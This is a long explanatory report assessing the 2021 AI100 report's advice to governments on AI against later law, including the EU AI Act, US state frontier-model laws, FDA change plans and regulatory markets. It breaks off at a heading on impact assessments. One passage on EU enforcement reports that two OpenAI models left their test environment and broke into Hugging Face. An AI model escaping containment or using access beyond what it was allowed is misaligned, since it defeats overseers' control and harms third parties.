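# What Stanford's AI100 report said in 2021 about how governments should act on AI, and what governments did

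## The 2021 report and its question about governments

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a project at Stanford University in which a panel of experts reports on the state of AI every five years. Reports appeared in 2016, 2021 and 2026. The 2021 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, answered fourteen questions about the field, from its most important advances to its most pressing dangers. Question seven (SQ7) was "How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?" The panel's answer covered law, public spending, diplomacy, weapons and how to keep rules up to date. Governments have since had five years to act on the advice.

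### How AI100 works

The project goes back to 2008, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft computer scientist and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's questions turned out to be too large for one study. According to AI100, Horvitz then proposed a 100-year programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. A Standing Committee of AI researchers and social scientists runs the programme and frames the questions. For each report, the committee recruits a separate Study Panel to write the answers.

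In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Barbara Grosz, the committee's first chair, and Peter Stone, who chaired the first panel, recall that the committee had expected several years of preparation for the 2016 report but had to compress the schedule when public interest in AI rose sharply. The panel kept to eight areas of life in North American cities and left out military AI. Its members came from fewer regions and disciplines than the organisers had wanted, and some readers noticed. The report ended by urging governments at all levels to acquire more expertise in AI and warning that "poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation would be a tragic mistake".

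The committee took longer over the second report. In 2019 it funded two workshops, chosen from more than 100 proposals. One was on software that predicts human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other was on AI in care work. The committee then recruited Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, to chair a panel of 17, which started in mid-autumn 2020 and worked remotely because of the pandemic. According to the preface of AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the members came from universities and company laboratories and covered law, political science, sociology and economics as well as computing. In Brown University's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021), Littman said almost half of the panel were social scientists.

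The panel wrote for four audiences: the general public, industry, governments (local, national and international), and AI researchers and their funders. The range of governments helps explain why so much of the advice in SQ7 is not addressed to a particular body. It is hard to name who has to act, or the law they should pass, in advice meant for a city council, the US Congress and the United Nations.

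Twelve of the fourteen questions were "standing questions", which the committee wants every later panel to answer again, and the other two came out of the workshops. AI100 credits the idea to Horvitz's observation that it takes at least two points to define a line. The 2016 panel had no such list, so the 2021 and 2026 answers are the first two sets that can be compared. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, confirms that the new panel answered twelve standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the 2021 panel's assessments.

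The 2021 and 2026 panels answered the same question but had different members, so differences between their answers may reflect a change in the world or a change of experts. The 2026 panel had 12 members and was led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales sat on both panels, but Wooldridge and several others were new. Checking the 2021 answer against what governments did avoids this problem.

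### The report and the EU AI Act

The 2021 report came out before most of the AI law now in force, but after the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The Commission made that proposal in April 2021, five months before the panel published its report.

The panel knew of the proposal but barely mentioned it. For April 2021, the main text of AI100's *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?* mentions only "a new Coordinated Plan on AI", a policy document that the Commission issued alongside the draft law. The panel called the plan a step toward a legal framework. The draft law itself appears only in note 6, as a link containing the document number 52021PC0206, where "PC" marks a Commission proposal. The main text calls Europe "the most active government body to date" in proposing rules for AI and mentions an earlier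 European Parliament text on high-risk technologies, but it doesn't say that the Commission had already proposed a complete bill.

The EU had already tried to write a general AI law by September 2021, so the panel can't be credited with foreseeing that it would. The Act's adoption was still to come (it entered into force in August 2024), as were the US executive orders on AI of 2023 and after.

The panel thought that a cross-industry approach, meaning one set of rules across many fields, might bring more consistency, but that it was "still too early" to form an informed policy of that kind. By then, the European Commission had already drafted one. The panel's remark follows a passage on how US agencies divide up the regulation of AI, and its example is data use, so the panel may have had only the United States in mind, though it did not say so.

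### How the answer is written

SQ7 covers six topics: law and regulation, research spending, international cooperation, a case study of lethal autonomous weapons, putting principles into practice, and "dynamic regulation", the panel's name for rules that can change as fast as the technology. Most of the text describes what governments and companies had already done. According to AI100, 24 countries allowed self-driving vehicles to operate in limited settings, 13 had discussed laws on autonomous weapons (only Belgium had passed one), and at least 117 statements of AI principles were published between 2015 and 2020.

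Sentences of three kinds run together in the text, and each needs a different check:

- **Description.** "Over 60 countries have engaged in national AI initiatives." This was either true or false in 2021, and later events have no bearing on it.
- **Expectation.** "AI will continue to strain existing processes and structures." Later events can bear this out or contradict it.
- **Recommendation.** "Governments need to invest more significantly in research, development, and regulation." Governments can follow this or not. Whether they were wise to is a further matter.

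The report makes few recommendations to governments, perhaps half a dozen sentences in all. Only two of them use the word "should" to make the recommendation. One is about school standards for teaching about AI, and the other is about spreading the study of good regulation from agency to agency. Elsewhere the panel wrote that something "is essential", "could help" or "merit[s] further consideration".

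The report gives no probabilities for its expectations and no deadlines or sums of money for its recommendations. Its only dated forecast comes from the data company Statista and is not about governments. It projected that social media users would rise from 48.3 percent of the world's population in 2020 to over 56 percent by 2025. The lack of dates and amounts makes the report harder to score later, because an undated expectation can always still come true, and almost any increase would literally satisfy a call to invest "more significantly".

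Some of the vagueness is probably there because 17 people had to agree. Littman told the university's student newspaper, in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, that there were fewer conflicts than expected, but that military AI was especially controversial. Some outspoken members saw it as a useful tool and others wanted a ban, and they had to find common ground. The published text reflects this compromise. On autonomous weapons, the panel described the positions of the smaller countries that wanted a ban and the large militaries that did not, and endorsed neither. It then turned to uses of AI that both camps could accept, in training, logistics and surveillance, and asked governments to make them safe.

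All 17 members signed the whole report. The notes to SQ7 cite work by three of them: Gillian Hadfield on regulation, Michael Horowitz on autonomy in weapons, and Terah Lyons as a co-author of the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field that grew out of AI100. We can tell from these citations whose research the panel drew on, but not who drafted which passage.

### The claims that can be checked

Nine claims in the answer are specific enough to check against the record. Quoted words are AI100's, and the right-hand column lists the kind of evidence that would support or contradict each claim.

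| Claim | The panel's words | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| *Expectations* | | |
| AI will go on straining existing regulation | "will continue to strain existing processes and structures" | Rules that governments delayed or rewrote because the technology had moved |
| Armed forces will use more AI | "appears inevitable" | AI in military training, logistics and surveillance |
| Cross-industry policy is premature | "still too early to formulate an informed policy" | Attempts at such rules, and how well they held up |
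| *Recommendations* | | |
| Spend more | "need to invest more significantly" | Public budgets for AI research and for regulators |
| Back principles with enforcement | "of limited utility if they are incompatible with instruments of oversight" | Duties with a regulator and penalties behind them |
| Adopt adaptive methods of rulemaking | "should be evangelized more widely, adopted by other agencies" | Agencies using such methods for AI |
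| Oversee social media internationally | "International oversight of some kind is essential" | A body or agreement with authority over platforms in many countries |
| Coordinate between countries | "could help ease tensions" | Agreements that include rival powers |
| Build military technical expertise | "will need to work hard" | Staff, testing and safety standards in defence ministries |

Some of these claims were safer than others. The panel wrote that regulators were "already struggling" and that navies had run weapons with automatic modes for decades, so its expectations about regulatory strain and military use extended trends that were already visible. Being right about them deserves only modest credit. The judgement on cross-industry rules was riskier, because governments could prove it wrong by acting against it.

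The panel used its strongest wording for its least specific recommendation, calling oversight of social media "essential" but describing it only as "of some kind". It also wrote that company statements on responsible AI principles do little unless they fit with tools governments can use to hold the companies to account. This implies, but doesn't state, that governments should provide such tools. The panel pressed hardest for spending, and returned to it in AI100's *Conclusions*, where it described government institutions as "still behind the curve" and in need of sustained money and time.

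Each recommendation can be judged by whether governments followed it, whether what they did lasted up to December 2026, and whether there is evidence that the report influenced them. The expectations need only be checked against what happened.

The parts of the test need separate answers, because a government may adopt a measure and drop it two years later, or do exactly what the panel urged without anyone in office having read the report. The second is a real possibility, since much of the advice was to extend things that some agencies were already doing. AI100 cited the US Food and Drug Administration's research on regulation and the Federal Aviation Administration's drone test sites as models. If another agency later copied either, it more likely got the idea from the agency that ran it than from the report.

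A government's acting after September 2021 does not show that the report influenced it. Better evidence would be an official document that cites the report, an official who credits it, or a government that asked its authors for help. For comparison, Grosz and Stone wrote that the 2016 report helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak in February 2017 at the announcement of a national AI strategy. Both were leaders of the project and had reason to think well of it, but they made specific claims about named governments, which an outsider could check.

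### Reception, and what the panel did not foresee

The warmest comments on the 2021 report came from people close to it. In Brown University's announcement, Horvitz was "impressed" and Stone, by then chair of the Standing Committee, called the report a "wonderful template" for later panels. The coverage hardly mentioned governments. They appear in part of one sentence near the end of Brown's announcement, where they share an "expanded" role with universities and industry. Far more of the announcement is about deepfakes, biased algorithms and the make-up of the panel. The Brown Daily Herald discussed SQ7 only in relation to military AI.

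AI100's leaders returned to policy in April 2024. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) listed ten priorities, among them diplomacy with all nations, "including authoritarian and autocratic governments", and laws to stop the deployment of powerful AI systems that fall short of standards of due diligence. The proposal for such laws is firmer than anything in SQ7. The paper cites the 2021 report, and Horvitz was then a member of the US president's council of science advisers. AI100 therefore had a connection to government, but that is not evidence that the report's advice reached officials through it.

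OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two documents. Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, who was on the 2026 panel but not the 2021 one, discussed this in an interview published in German as hpd's *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden*. He said the 2021 report was very positive about the potential for rapid progress but failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became a mainstream subject and billions of people came to use it regularly. Rahwan's explanation is that progress usually has to wait for new ideas, but this time much of it came from larger models and more data. Wooldridge addressed the same question at a seminar in November 2026. According to Stanford HAI's notice for the seminar, *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), it would cover why insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go.

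The report deserves some allowance because Littman wanted it to be a "time capsule" of what was on people's minds in 2021, which is a different aim from forecasting. According to Brown University, the advances the panel noted included systems whose original text was hard to tell from a person's, but the panel missed how soon the general public would be using them.

The answer to SQ7 never mentions chatbots or language models. Its examples are self-driving cars, medical software, facial recognition, drones and social media. Apart from social media, where the panel admitted that responsibility was unclear, most of these have an obvious agency or body of law to deal with them. The omission matters because no obvious agency or body of law covers a chatbot that gives medical, legal and financial advice in the same conversation.

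## One law for AI or separate rules for each field

Chatbots fit badly into the regulatory system that the 2021 panel described. AI100 called AI "a constellation of capabilities being applied to diverse domains" and wrote that the US government therefore regulates it product by product, through existing agencies. The Department of Transportation issues guidance on self-driving cars, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical software. The panel judged it "still too early" for cross-industry rules but did not say what knowledge was missing or how to tell when the time had come.

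The 2016 panel had gone further. AI100's *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)* (2021) reprints its consensus that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ so much between fields. The 2016 panel wanted each industry to get its own rules as the need arose. By 2021 the objection was about timing rather than principle, and the second panel did not explain the change.

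Lawmakers still struggle to define AI. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Wayne Law Review*, argues that many nations are trying to regulate AI but few can define it, and says the EU has a "definition problem". The European Commission has had to publish separate guidelines on which software the AI Act covers. The point about differing risks is easier to answer, because a general law can impose different duties on different uses.

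### A hiring tool under each approach

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a program sorts the applicants' CVs. Congress did not have to pass a new law to cover such programs, and the agency that enforces Title VII, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, knows hiring well. But the law is mostly enforced after discrimination has happened. Nobody has to inspect the program before it goes on sale, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. The law was also written with employers in mind, so it took a lawsuit to test whether it covers the software's maker. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a vendor of screening software could be liable as the employers' agent.

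Under the EU AI Act the same program is a "high-risk" system. Its maker will have to assess and reduce the risks before selling it, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the program so that a person can oversee it. The employer will have duties too, including telling candidates that it uses such a system. Makers of software that scores loan applications or marks exams will face the same requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, justifies this by saying that in all these fields it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. The drawbacks are paperwork before any harm has occurred and some overlap with employment and data protection law.

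Separate rules look better for medical devices. Regulators already check many devices before sale, and Google's *Engaging policy stakeholders on issues in AI governance* argues that device rules should continue to apply whether or not a device contains AI. Google has an interest in lighter regulation, but the argument is sound for devices. It doesn't help with hiring software, which no comparable body inspects before sale, or with general chatbots.

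The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that binding rules need not stifle innovation, because clear ones let companies experiment without worrying about legal exposure. But the EU has struggled to make its rules clear.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The Act has four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images and emotion recognition at work or in schools. The second level covers high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of how people use them (hiring, credit, exams), and others because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as software in robot-assisted surgery. The main duty at the third level is to be open with users. For example, a chatbot's maker must ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. The Act places no new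 duties on the remaining systems, which make up most AI.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fall outside this scheme. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, added one during the negotiations. Under the rules described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

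The duties arrive in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the later dates through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This is the position on 5 December 2026:

| Date | What applies | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans | In force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers | In force |
| 2 August 2026 | Labelling and disclosure duties; Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | In force |
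| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI output by generators already on sale before August | In force for three days |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses, including hiring | Postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 |

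The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for hiring tools would have begun. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. So for now, a European applicant rejected by a CV-sorting program depends on discrimination and data protection law, much as an American applicant depends on the Civil Rights Act.

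### Was it too early?

The strongest evidence for the panel's caution is that the Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The draft classified AI by its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the draft. If the EU had passed the draft unchanged, its first AI law would have had no specific rules for the models that most people now use.

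The delay to the standards also supports the panel's view. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves much of the detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Parliament timeline, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Some of the delay is because committees are ordinarily slow. But if experts can't settle in three years how to show that a system is accurate enough, legislators probably didn't know either. Delays in appointing national authorities are weaker evidence, since governments can be slow to appoint a regulator for any law.

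The amending law partly returned machinery to separate rules. Because the AI Act and the EU's machinery law might overlap, the legislators decided to "move to a sectoral approach", and most of the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. But the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. The legislators also let the Commission limit the Act's duties for other products whose own rules protect people equally well.

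Much of the Act still took effect on schedule, including the first bans and the duties for general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. Legislators also used the amending law to ban "nudification" apps, a harm that few people had in mind in 2021. The whole revision took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025.

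Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the revision's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU gained time but left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. If Raposo is right, delaying the duties won't solve the problem, because the problem is what they require.

The delays suggest that the panel was right about detailed technical duties for high-risk systems, which the EU wrote before anyone could say precisely how to meet them. The panel was too cautious about bans and disclosure rules, because a legislator doesn't need a technical standard to decide that a chatbot should not pass for a person. But the EU adopted its law only in 2024, so the panel's caution could still have been right in 2021.

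### The United States

The 2016 panel thought American law was unlikely to cover AI comprehensively in the near term, and ten years later it still does not. The nearest thing to a national policy was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Most of the order followed the pattern the 2021 panel had described, instructing agencies to write guidance for their own fields. It also introduced a new requirement that companies training a model with more than 10^26 calculations report the training and the results of their safety tests to the Department of Commerce. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

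States then passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

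Trump tried to stop this in an order of December 2025. It directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Department of Commerce to identify the laws it found too burdensome, with some federal broadband money at stake for the states concerned. But a president can't repeal a state law. That takes a court or Congress, so the argument moved to Congress, where members have tied new federal duties to the removal of state ones:

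- In June 2026 the representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes it as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier models.
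- Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

None of this had become law by early December. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

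California, New York and the EU's chapter on general-purpose models regulate the developer of a very capable model, whatever field its customers work in. The panel did not consider this approach, which avoids much of the 2016 panel's difficulty with definitions because a computing threshold is easier to apply than a definition of AI. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and a CV-sorting program that treats women unfairly falls far below any such threshold.

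### China and Canada

China has binding rules but no general AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has led the writing of rules for one technology after another: recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic media ("deep synthesis") in January 2023 and public generative AI services in August 2023. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Each set of rules covers one kind of system across all industries, which falls between the two approaches the panel discussed, a single AI law and separate rules for each field. This let China regulate chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's release, but it has also produced a growing number of overlapping measures. China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

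The panel mistakenly treated Canada's Bill C-11 as still pending. It wrote that the bill "proposes regulation of automated decision systems" and praised it for giving people a stronger right to an explanation than EU law did. But the bill, introduced in November 2020, had died when Parliament was dissolved for an election on 15 August 2021, a month before the report came out. Its successor, Bill C-27 of June 2022, contained a broader Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, with duties for "high-impact" systems. That bill died too, when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada is a useful comparison with the EU because it shows that a government can start early on a general law and still not pass one.

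### From principles to enforcement

The panel judged the AI principles it counted, most of them written by companies, to be "of limited utility" without public enforcement. Companies later made more promises. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test models for dangers before release and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks.

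Governments have since turned several of these promises into duties. The EU now requires providers of the most advanced models to test them for safety, and both the EU and China require AI output to be marked. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can penalise them for breaking it. The voluntary documents were therefore of some use as rough drafts for legislation. The panel had allowed for this, noting that many people saw such work as "a precursor, or essential ingredient, to effective policy-making".

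Enforcement is recent and limited. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 percent for other breaches, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. On 24 August the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also asked providers of the most advanced models about their additional duties.

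An incident in July had already shown how much the Office depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

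The high-risk duties are still a year or more away, so "fully" is an exaggeration. Staffing also raises doubts, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The deadline for member states to tell the Commission which body would be their single contact point for enforcement was August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. The panel was right that principles are weak without enforcement, but a statute with few staff to apply it may have some of the same weakness.

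### Social media

No worldwide regulator oversees social media, despite the panel's call for international oversight. The closest thing is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission directly supervises platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create, reduce them and pay for independent audits, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for misleading account verification and for giving researchers and the public poor access to data.

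The panel asked for "international oversight of some kind", and on a literal reading governments provided it, since the European Commission has power over platforms in 27 countries. The Commission had already proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, nine months before the report, but the panel did not mention it. People outside the EU have no claim to the Act's protection, although some may benefit when a company changes its product everywhere. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission also enforces the AI Act for AI systems built into these very large platforms, including their chatbots.

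Elsewhere, oversight is national and increasingly focused on children. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Denmark, Malaysia and Spain have also announced age limits. The limits differ (Denmark chose 15, with exceptions for parental consent), so a company operating in all four countries has to check ages against each country's rules.

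## Methods for keeping rules up to date

The AI100 panel wrote that "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly". It said rules fall behind technology because policy takes time to make and because rules are hard to change once they are law. It offered four remedies (research on regulation itself, private regulators, impact assessments and testing) but did not say which problem each was meant to solve. The difference between the two problems matters because a government can change its rules quickly without bringing them up to date. Much of the EU's quick revision of the AI Act, for example, consisted of postponements.

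### Regulatory science

Regulatory science is research into the tools, tests and evidence that a regulator needs to make good decisions. The panel wanted other agencies to copy the FDA, which invests heavily in it. The panel thought such research could help answer questions such as whether AI should count as "a device, an aid, or a replacement for workers", since each answer would lead to different rules.

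The FDA's main problem with AI was that it approves a device in a fixed form. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* explains that this assumes the device won't change after approval, but makers of AI devices keep retraining their models on new data. If every retraining needs a new application, patients may be left with an older and worse version.

The FDA first tried vetting developers instead of products. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* describes a pilot launched in 2017 in which companies that demonstrated "organizational excellence" could get faster reviews. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 after concluding that it would need new powers from Congress to go further.

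The FDA's second attempt, the pre-approved change plan, is now in use. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a device maker describes in its original application the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

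Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has been through the process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (how often it catches the disease) and specificity (how often it correctly rules the disease out). The developers could not use the same patient's data in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also had to check that the update performed no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

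The FDA took more than five years to develop its policy on change plans, from a discussion paper in 2019 to final guidance in December 2024, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The number of authorised AI devices grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025. Of the 168 authorised in 2024, only 28 had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. That share may have risen since, because nearly all of 2024 came before the final guidance.

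A change plan only works for changes that the maker can describe in advance, such as retraining a lung classifier on more scans. It suits a general chatbot poorly, because the developer often discovers what a new version can do only after training it.

The idea has spread more among medical regulators abroad than among other American agencies. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts jointly published principles for machine learning in 2021. The EU AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that a provider specified at the first one. The closest equivalent in the United States is the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which studies how to measure AI risks and published a framework for managing them in January 2023. But NIST is not a regulator, and it is hard to find an American agency outside medicine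 that has built a comparable programme into its AI rulemaking.

### Regulatory markets

The panel described its second remedy as a system in which "governments would hire private companies to act as regulators". This is slightly wrong, because in the proposal it cited the regulated companies do the hiring. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, set out a scheme with four steps, using commercial drones as their example:

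1. **Government sets the outcome.** It might set a limit on how often attackers succeed in fooling a drone's vision software, which they can do by altering an image very slightly.
2. **Private regulators apply for licences.** Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome, but it chooses the methods. One might keep a secret collection of attacks and try them on every client's software.
3. **Every drone company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator.** The company can choose which one, and can switch. The regulator can impose requirements and fines.
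4. **Government audits the regulators.** It might attack some drones itself, and it can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

The argument for private regulators is based on money and expertise. Clark and Hadfield noted that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. They hoped that safety engineers would leave AI companies to found regulators. Government would then oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

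Regulators could compete for clients by being lenient. Suppose a city allows one successful attack per 10,000 drone flights. Regulator A meets the target and charges $100,000 a year. Regulator B skips the hardest tests and charges $60,000, and its clients suffer five successful attacks per 10,000 flights. A drone company saves $40,000 a year by moving from A to B, while much of the damage falls on other people. If the city never checks, A must cut its tests or lose its clients.

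Checking one company at a time may not expose the higher rate of successful attacks under regulator B. A company that makes 1,000 flights a year should expect one successful attack every ten years under A and one every two years under B, so a year without an attack proves little. Auditing the regulator lets the city pool the evidence from all of that regulator's clients. If B has 20 such clients, the city should see about ten successful attacks a year among them, compared with two under A. Pooling doesn't help with disasters so rare that nobody has yet seen one, which are the main concern of the state laws on frontier models.

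Clark and Hadfield gave examples of the danger. Since the 1970s, credit rating agencies have charged bond issuers rather than investors. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let manufacturers' own staff do much of the certification work. One FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 of these employees and reviewed the work of nine of them in the 2014 fiscal year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

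Clark and Hadfield propose four safeguards: independence from the regulated companies, limits on each regulator's market share, rules that make switching regulators easy, and a government agency with the budget and the will to revoke regulators' licences. The limit on market share would also keep any regulator from becoming too important to close, as the rating agencies did. These safeguards may not be enough for the most advanced AI, because Clark and Hadfield concede that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI.

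### What American states did with the idea

Since 2025 several states have considered "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI systems with some form of state approval. Fathom, a non-profit, has led the campaign for them. According to Pillsbury, the original version of Fathom's California bill, SB 813, would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against certain lawsuits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill did not fully advance that year.

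California enacted a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving verifiers. Companies do not have to use a verifier, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors (CIO Dive).

Connecticut approved a pilot in May, which will run from October 2027 to March 2031 with up to five verifiers. According to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis of the bill, a verified company can use the result as evidence if someone sues it for injury or property damage, unless it behaved recklessly or misled the verifier. It can't use the result against the state's attorney general. Connecticut can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent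 and the failure reflects a material flaw in the verifier's methods.

Illinois went furthest, requiring large developers of frontier models to pay for an independent audit every year from January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). But the auditors check each company's compliance with its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)).

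| | Who sets the safety standard | Does the state approve the checkers? | Must companies use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield's proposal | Government | Yes | Yes |
| California | No fixed standard; verifiers propose their methods | Yes | No |
| Connecticut | Verifiers propose it, the state approves | Yes | No |
| Illinois | Largely the developer, in its published safety plan | No, but the law sets qualifications | Yes, if a large frontier developer |

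None of the three states has adopted the central part of the proposal, in which government decides what outcome companies must reach. Only Illinois makes anyone buy the service. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes that government can make every company work with a regulator. Without that power, companies will buy a certificate only if they think it is worth the price, and the slightly better evidence it gives them in a lawsuit may not be worth much.

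One reasonable argument for California's caution is that a state should establish who is qualified to audit AI before it requires anyone to hire an auditor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several earlier bills that lost their audit requirements before passage or never became law. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", and the committee thought the lack of rules for auditors was the main obstacle. The risk of this approach is that few people will train for a profession with no guaranteed customers.

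Other states are further behind. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026 (Fathom, 2026), and an Ohio bill for voluntary licensing was still in a House committee in May. The Obernolte–Trahan draft in Congress would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

Hadfield testified for the Ohio bill, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page, and publicly welcomed the Connecticut pilot. This is the clearest link between an idea in SQ7 and a statute. But it came about through Hadfield's own work and Fathom's lobbying, so it is weak evidence that the AI100 report influenced anyone.

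### Impact assessments

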